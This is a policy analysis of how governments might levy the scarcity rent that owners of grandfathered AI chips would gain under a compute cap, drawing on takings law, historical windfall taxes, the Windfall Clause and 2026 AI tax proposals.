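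Sending the money directly to other companies could also raise a takings problem. Fed Circuit Blog's *King v. United States* describes a petition on whether a government automatically commits a taking if it authorizes one private party to appropriate another's vested right to money. A levy on future chip rents would be less open to this objection than an order to hand over rents that tenants already owed. Paying the levy into the treasury and helping start-ups through ordinary public spending would be safer still.

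The *Pung* case shows how the Takings Clause can apply to the collection of a tax even when the tax is lawful. A Michigan county sold the Pung family's house over a disputed tax debt of $2,241.93. The house had an assessed value of $194,400 but brought only $76,008 at auction. The family wanted compensation based on the house's market value. The Court held that the county owed them only the auction price minus the debt, provided it had conducted the sale fairly. Under the family's approach, a government that seized property to collect a debt might have to pay the debtor more than the sale had raised.

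If a chip owner failed to pay a $4 million levy, the government could likewise seize and auction a cluster worth $30 million. If the auction raised $18 million, the owner would normally receive $14 million, rather than the $26 million difference between the cluster's market value and the debt. The owner would have a better objection if the government sold more chips than it needed to. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch on this point, argued that tax collectors historically could sell only as much property as was needed to cover the debt. The majority left open whether a different rule applies to separate pieces of property, discussing an 1879 case in which a sheriff sold nine cows when seven would have been enough.

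## What the cases imply for a levy on grandfathered chips

In each of the eight episodes below, a government took, or tried to take, part of a gain that had come to existing owners. The table leaves out the wartime requisitions of tugs and pepper because they concerned what a state must pay for goods rather than what it may collect from their owners.

| Case | What created the gain | Had holders paid for the asset? | Baseline | Did the measure reach back? | What courts and events did |
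|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British land, 1910 and 1947 | Growing towns, then planning law | Mostly | Site value in 1909; value in existing use from 1947 | No | Parliament ended both taxes within about a decade |
| US silver, 1934 | Government purchases | Yes | The owner's cost | 35 days | The Supreme Court upheld the tax; Congress repealed it in 1963 |
| US oil, 1980 | Decontrol and a jump in world prices | Yes | Roughly the 1979 price, plus inflation | One month | The Supreme Court upheld the tax; falling prices emptied it |
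| Icelandic fishing quotas, from 1984 | State limits on catches | First holders no, later buyers yes | None; the fee is a share of estimated profit | No | The Supreme Court left Parliament free to charge more, and it did |
| East German land, 1992 | A statute of 1990 | No | What heirs could have kept under the old rules | Two years | The Strasbourg court accepted it without compensation |
| British utilities, 1997 | Cheap sale by the state | Yes | The sale price | Yes, to profits of past years | The tax met its target, partly at later shareholders' expense |
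| European carbon allowances, from 2005 | A cap on emissions | Allowances no, power stations yes | In Spain, the electricity price without the cost of carbon | In Spain, to the start of 2006 | Spain's levy survived; the Czech and Slovak taxes did not |
| European energy, 2022 | War and lost gas supplies | Yes | €180 per MWh; 120% of average earlier profit | Some national laws did | Germany's electricity levy survived; the EU profits levy awaited judgment in December 2026 |

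Chips under a cap most resemble silver and the Spanish nuclear stations. Owners had bought both before a public measure raised their value, and the government then took a share of the increase. Silver earns nothing until it is sold, so the United States taxed the gain at sale. The nuclear stations earned the higher price on every megawatt-hour, as an H100 would on every hour of use. Spain's method therefore suits chips better, though the silver tax is the more useful precedent in an American court.

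The first holders of the quotas, allowances and East German plots paid nothing for them, so these cases are better precedents for a free right to buy replacement chips than for the chips themselves. Much of the gain to oil producers in 1980 and wind farms in 2022 came from events abroad. The public would have a stronger claim on chip owners than it had on those producers, because its own government would have caused the shortage.

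Fast valuation matters more for chips than for any other asset in the table. Britain's valuers were still at work ten years after the land duties began, but the land could still be taxed. An H100 might be scrap before a valuation that slow was finished. Unusually many chip owners also use the asset themselves and never receive a market price for it. The closest case is Iceland's fishing companies, which have their own processing plants.

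Courts ended few of these measures. Falling prices, high administrative costs and changes of government did more damage. The levies that worked best relied on figures that somebody already recorded, such as a mining royalty or the price of a carbon allowance. The eight cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how likely a levy on chips is to fail, but they suggest that it is more likely to fail because of problems with its baseline than because of legal problems.

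### The gain on a fleet of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s and keeps them in constant use for three years, while a cap holds the rent at $4.00 an hour. Without the cap, the rent would have started at $2.35, the March 2026 price, and fallen 15 percent a year as new chips came into service. The fleet supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year.

| Year | Rent without the cap | Gain per hour | Gain on the fleet | 20% levy | 50% levy | 90% levy on rent above $2.80 |
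|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.35 | $1.65 | $145 million | $29 million | $72 million | $95 million |
| 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $175 million | $35 million | $88 million | $95 million |
| 3 | $1.70 | $2.30 | $202 million | $40 million | $101 million | $95 million |
| Total | | | $522 million | $104 million | $261 million | $284 million |

The total undiscounted gain is about $52,000 a chip, well above the $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025. The annual gain grows even though the rent stays constant, because without the cap the rent would keep falling.

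The levy in the last column is modeled on the European electricity levies of 2022. Because its 90 percent rate applies only above a fixed ceiling, it takes 65 percent of the gain in the first year and 47 percent in the third. Over the three years, it collects only slightly more than a 50 percent levy on the whole gain would.

All this assumes that owners may use their chips freely. If the same law idled the chips for a fifth of the hours, the company would collect $4.00 an hour for four hours out of five, or $3.20 an hour averaged over all five. Without the law it would have rented out all five. The gain falls to about $311 million, leaving aside any electricity the company saves, so a 20 percent cut in hours removes 40 percent of the gain. A 50 percent levy calculated only on the hours worked would still collect $209 million, two thirds of the company's actual gain.

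### What each baseline misses

Freezing the baseline at the rent just before the cap is simple, but it would put the fleet's gain at $434 million. That is $88 million too low, because it leaves out the fall in rent that the cap prevented. The error starts at zero and grows every year.

The owner's purchase price, which the silver tax used, is a worse baseline for chips. A company that ran its H100s until they wore out would never sell them, so a tax on sales would collect nothing from it. If it did sell, it would usually show a loss, because chips lose value with age even under a cap.

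The EU's solidarity contribution used a company's past profits as its baseline. A levy on grandfathered chips with the same baseline would measure the change in the whole company's profits rather than the gain from its chips. It would miss the windfall of a holder whose AI services lose money, and it would overcharge a holder that would have grown fast without the windfall.

A published ceiling such as $2.80 leaves a known part of the gain untaxed. Here that part, between the falling baseline and the ceiling, is $206 million. The treasury loses revenue, but the ceiling protects owners if officials have misjudged the market.

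The falling baseline captures the whole gain if the forecast behind it is right. H100 rents fell by about 19 percent a year between early 2023 and October 2025. At that pace, the gain would be $544 million instead of $522 million. But rents then rose almost 40 percent in five months, which a forecast of steady decline would have missed. If strong demand would have kept the uncapped rent at $3.00 for all three years, the cap added only $263 million. The 50 percent levy in the table would take nearly all of that gain, the 90 percent levy above $2.80 would take more than all of it, and the 20 percent levy would take 40 percent.

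An error that large is a better reason for a moderate rate than any claim that owners deserve half the gain. It is also a reason for officials to revise the baseline every few months, using auction prices for new-chip permits if the cap auctions them.

### Announcing a levy with the cap, or adding one later

A levy faces the weakest objections if the government announces it on the day of the cap and charges it only on later rents. Owners have little claim to those rents on grounds of desert, investment risk or reliance, because they neither created the rents nor counted on them, and the argument from unearned increment applies fully. The burden also stays with those who held chips when the cap began, since later buyers will pay less for the chips to account for the levy.

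American law would probably allow a levy on grandfathered chips in the form of a surcharge on rental income. European states have wide discretion over taxes, and giving notice of the levy on the first day would answer most complaints about holders' expectations. In Germany, the levy would have to be a type of tax that the constitution recognizes, and an EU-wide levy would normally need every member state's consent.

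Officials would have to publish a formula before seeing how the market behaved under a cap. A levy set as a share of the difference between market rent and a revisable baseline would handle that uncertainty best, because it would collect nothing if the shortage disappeared. Where a long lease at an old price leaves the gain with the tenant, the law should charge the tenant instead of the owner.

If a legislature took a year to pass a levy on the example fleet and taxed only rents earned after that, it would miss $145 million, or 28 percent of the gain. If it took two years, it would miss 61 percent. Such delays create pressure to make the levy retroactive.

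The moral case for a levy on past gains is weaker than it looks. Owners deserve last year's scarcity rent no more than next year's, but they may already have spent it in good faith, and some of those who gained will have sold their chips.

The longer a government waits to pass the levy, the greater the legal risk. American courts have accepted a tax that reached back a month and corrections that reached back a little over a year. A surcharge on the previous year's rents would have a good chance of being upheld there. German courts would normally reject a tax on a year that had already closed. At the European Court of Human Rights, much would depend on whether the levy took only a true windfall or, because of a bad baseline, ordinary income as well. A government that expects to need time can avoid most of these problems by publishing its intention and formula with the cap and passing the detailed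 law within the same tax year.

### A charge for keeping chips in operation

A charge on each hour of use would reach companies that run their own chips, which a tax on rental income would miss. Virginia has something like it for data centers. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that in 2026 the state's lawmakers kept a sales tax exemption for data center equipment and added an excise on the electricity that data centers consume, which it calls the first of its kind in the nation. Electricity is easy to meter but a poor guide to scarcity rent, since an older chip may use more power for the same work and earn less.

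The main danger is setting the levy at a fixed amount. Suppose Congress charged 83 cents an hour, half of the first year's gain in the example. If demand then weakened and the market rent fell to $2.50, the cap would be adding only 15 cents to the $2.35 baseline. The owner would keep $1.67 after the charge, less than if there had been no cap. Such a charge could defeat the owner's reliance claim to keep using the machine. Tying the charge to a published index of actual rents would prevent this.

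In the United States, an excise on use would also be legally safer than a license fee of the same amount, because courts might review the fee the way they review payments required for building permits. Either charge should apply from the day the law takes effect.

### Buying the chips at pre-cap prices

A government could also buy the chips and keep the scarcity rent itself. The example fleet would cost $310 million at the 2025 price of new H100s. At $4.00 an hour, the government would collect $350 million in rent in the first year, before paying for electricity, space and staff. It could auction short leases so that start-ups could bid for computing on the same terms as the former owners, which none of the levies would achieve.

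If the purchase came after prices had risen, the parties would argue over the scarcity premium. For this fleet, the premium is worth about $428 million at the outset, more than the chips cost, assuming buyers want a 10 percent return and each year's gain arrives at the end of the year. The wartime cases would help the government, while the Supreme Court's recent insistence on market value would help the owners.

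Morally, a forced sale at the old price takes no more of the owner's investment than a full levy would, but the owner also loses the cluster. A company that has built its software and contracts around a cluster loses more than the resale value of its parts. If the government bought every cluster, the whole industry would have to rent compute from it, which would give it power over AI companies. A purchase makes most sense for clusters that the government wants out of private hands for safety reasons.

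### The Windfall Clause and other promises

Companies could instead promise to share a windfall before anyone knew who would receive it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could earn only through an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The donations were intended to benefit humanity broadly.

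A signatory's obligation would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Annual profit as a share of world product | Share of profit in this band that the company would donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of the $2.41 trillion in the second band and 20 percent of the $2.32 trillion in the third, or $488 billion in all.

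Gains from a chip cap would create little or no obligation on this scale. If world product is $100 trillion, the obligation begins at $100 billion of profit a year. At the third-year gain of $2.30 an hour per chip, a holder would need about five million H100s to reach that threshold from scarcity rent alone, and would then owe 1 percent of any profit above it. O'Keefe and colleagues were writing about breakthroughs, but a company can collect scarcity rent without making one.

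O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument transfers better. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what was known at the time. The researchers calculated that a company with a 1 percent chance of windfall profits would give up only about $650 million in present value by promising to share them, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compared the promise to stock options, which are cheap to grant and may later become enormously valuable.

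For the same reason, a chip pledge has to come early. If directors thought a cap was 5 percent likely, promising half of the example fleet's gain would cost the company about $13 million on average. If they thought it was 80 percent likely, the cost would be $209 million, and shareholders could fairly ask what the company would get in return.

A binding pledge would answer the reliance argument completely, since holders can't object to a payment they agreed to. It would also avoid the rules on takings and retroactive taxes. But it would bind only the companies that signed, so a rival that refused would keep its whole windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation might be preferable overall and that companies might find ways around their promises. They defended the clause by arguing that it needs no political majority and can send money across borders.

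*Democratising AI* (2023) presented the windfall clause as a middle way for companies that chose to adopt it, amid worries that taxes might not be enough, and in 2026 economists still listed such clauses among measures to prepare for advanced AI. Large owners of computing signed a different pledge in March 2026, when executives of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Oracle and OpenAI promised at the White House to cover more of their data centers' energy costs. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted that the document contained no specific new policies for financing or building energy projects, and The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* noted that it had no legal force. That companies made this promise while facing public anger over electricity bills is weak evidence that they would sign away half of a windfall under a contract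 that a court could enforce.

### The AI taxes proposed in 2026

American politicians and researchers proposed many taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to pay for lost jobs or the local effects of data centers. None of the proposals described below is aimed specifically at the gain existing owners would get from a limit on chips.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, is the longest catalog of AI taxes and recommends no single approach. It lists two chip taxes: a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Its windfall profits tax (number 23) comes closest to a levy on scarcity rent. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A windfall tax on profits would therefore collect nothing from them, however many valuable chips they owned.

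Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has the most detailed plan. In August, he released the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which would end several tax breaks for new data centers and charge their operators a low single-digit percentage of gross receipts. On 23 October, he published draft legislation for the plan, along with a bill to help workers displaced by AI (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions*, 2026).

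A 3 percent tax on receipts would apply equally to scarcity rent and all other receipts. The example fleet would owe about $10.5 million a year, or $31.5 million over three years, and only half of that would come from the cap's effect on rents. The tax also ignores costs, so a data center with receipts of $100 million and a profit of $3 million would owe its entire profit. Michel (2026) makes this kind of objection in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The objection applies much less to a levy on the difference between capped and uncapped rent.

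Wyden's treatment of older equipment is the opposite of what a scarcity levy would need. For all but the largest companies, the tax would shrink in proportion to the share of assets that entered service before 2024. If a data center had $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent. That is fair if the aim is to charge companies for the effects of the recent building boom. Under a cap, it would favor owners of grandfathered chips over anyone who bought new ones.

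The plan offers a way to tax companies that use their own computing. For operators with very large holdings, perhaps more than $25 billion of data center assets, officials would calculate minimum receipts by adding part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a markup for profit. The company would pay tax on that minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher, so it could not avoid the tax by not billing itself. The same rule would cover a data center that sold more than half its services to one very large customer. But the minimum is based on costs, so it would barely change if a cap raised the rental value of a chip from $2.35 to $4.00. A scarcity levy could use the same rule with market rent in place of the cost figure.

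Other bills would tax what data centers consume or produce. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers above one megawatt, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, so the tax would come to one to two cents an hour, compared with the $1.65 that the cap adds in the example. Representative Greg Casar would tax tokens at a rate that rises and falls with unemployment. The money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care work (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Companies would owe the token tax whether or not their chips were scarce.

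Senator Sanders's bill of June 2026 would give the federal government a 50 percent share in leading AI companies (Bramwell 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, written for the LPE Project by the legal scholars behind the idea, calls it an equity tax that would give the public both revenue and a voice inside the companies. It would capture half of a company's scarcity gains, but also half of everything else, including the rewards of good research. A cloud company that owned many chips but didn't count as a leading AI company would pay nothing.

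Economists have come closer than legislators to addressing a cap. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, recommend that today's governments tax rent heavily where they can and spare the normal return that persuades people to invest. They acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish rent from a reward for risk and to treat losses like gains. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, agree that taxing a true windfall does not reduce investment, but they think the windfall would be hard to capture under the current tax system and that serious revenue could be years away.

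Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on computing power for the near future, because companies would install less of it. That objection mostly doesn't apply under a binding cap, which already fixes the number of chips. Capped chips would then belong with the fixed resources they do want to tax, such as unimproved land and radio spectrum. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, an entry in a wiki on George's ideas, quotes an argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that in the long run the benefits of technical progress will go to whatever factor nobody can reproduce. A production cap would make chips such a factor by law.

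The usual political objection to taxing AI also weakens under an international cap. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that taxing AI would slow it down and send it elsewhere. A country that had joined an international cap would already have accepted slower growth in computing, and its partners would be under the same limit. The objection would still hold if one country imposed a cap alone.

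### Who should receive the money

If holders owe the gain because a public rule created it, the natural recipient is the public. The treasury can use the money for anything, including lower taxes. Wyden's staff suggest giving priority to people harmed by AI. That may be a good use of the revenue, but it would not be compensation for the cap. A worker who lost a job to AI was replaced by systems running on existing computing, and a cap might have delayed that loss.

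Paying the levy to the treasury has a serious drawback: it gives the government a reason to keep chips scarce. In the earlier example, users want twelve million chips at $2.00 an hour, the cap allows ten million, and the price rises to $2.88. A levy of half the increase would raise about $39 billion a year. If the government tightened the cap to nine million chips, the price would rise to about $3.56 and the revenue to $61 billion. Over time, the government could come to rely on this income and become reluctant to loosen a cap meant for safety. One safeguard would be to have an agency with no interest in the revenue set the cap, and to keep the money out of the ordinary budget.

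Firms that the cap shut out have suffered a more definite loss than the general public. A start-up that would have bought 1,000 H100s and now has to rent them at $4.00 instead of $2.35 pays an extra $14.5 million in the first year, and the money goes directly to a holder. But companies that always rented their computing pay the same increase, and many of their customers pay for it through higher prices. It would also be hard to identify the other excluded firms, since anyone can claim to have been about to buy chips.

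The form of payment is also a problem. A subsidy for each hour of computing rented would mostly raise rents, so the money would go back to the holders. A fixed sum based on how much computing each firm rented before the cap would avoid that, but it would reward past use and give the newest companies nothing. Excluded firms have a better claim to fair access than to cash. Auctions for replacement chips would provide fair access, and so would short leases on any chips the state had bought.

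Other countries' claims depend on how the cap came about. If the United States limited its own factories for its own reasons, foreign buyers would be harmed in much the same way as under any export control. Under a treaty, by contrast, a country with almost no chips that agreed to stay under a global limit would give up much of its chance to catch up, while companies in a few rich countries collected the scarcity rent and their governments collected the levy. For much the same reason, O'Keefe and colleagues saw the ability to share money internationally as a main advantage of a private pledge over taxation.

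Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a global tax on corporate profits, with higher rates for the most profitable companies. The tax would build on the minimum tax that governments negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and is meant to address the risk that AI will erode most countries' tax bases. But revenue from a minimum tax tends to go to the countries where companies have their headquarters or operations, so a country without data centers might receive little unless the rules required the revenue to be shared.

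A treaty that capped chips could set that share directly, for example by sending a fixed part of each country's levy to members with few chips per person. Those members would have a fair claim to it, because their restraint would help keep the cap in force. The coalition would also have a practical reason to pay them, since a country that stayed outside could host unregistered chips.
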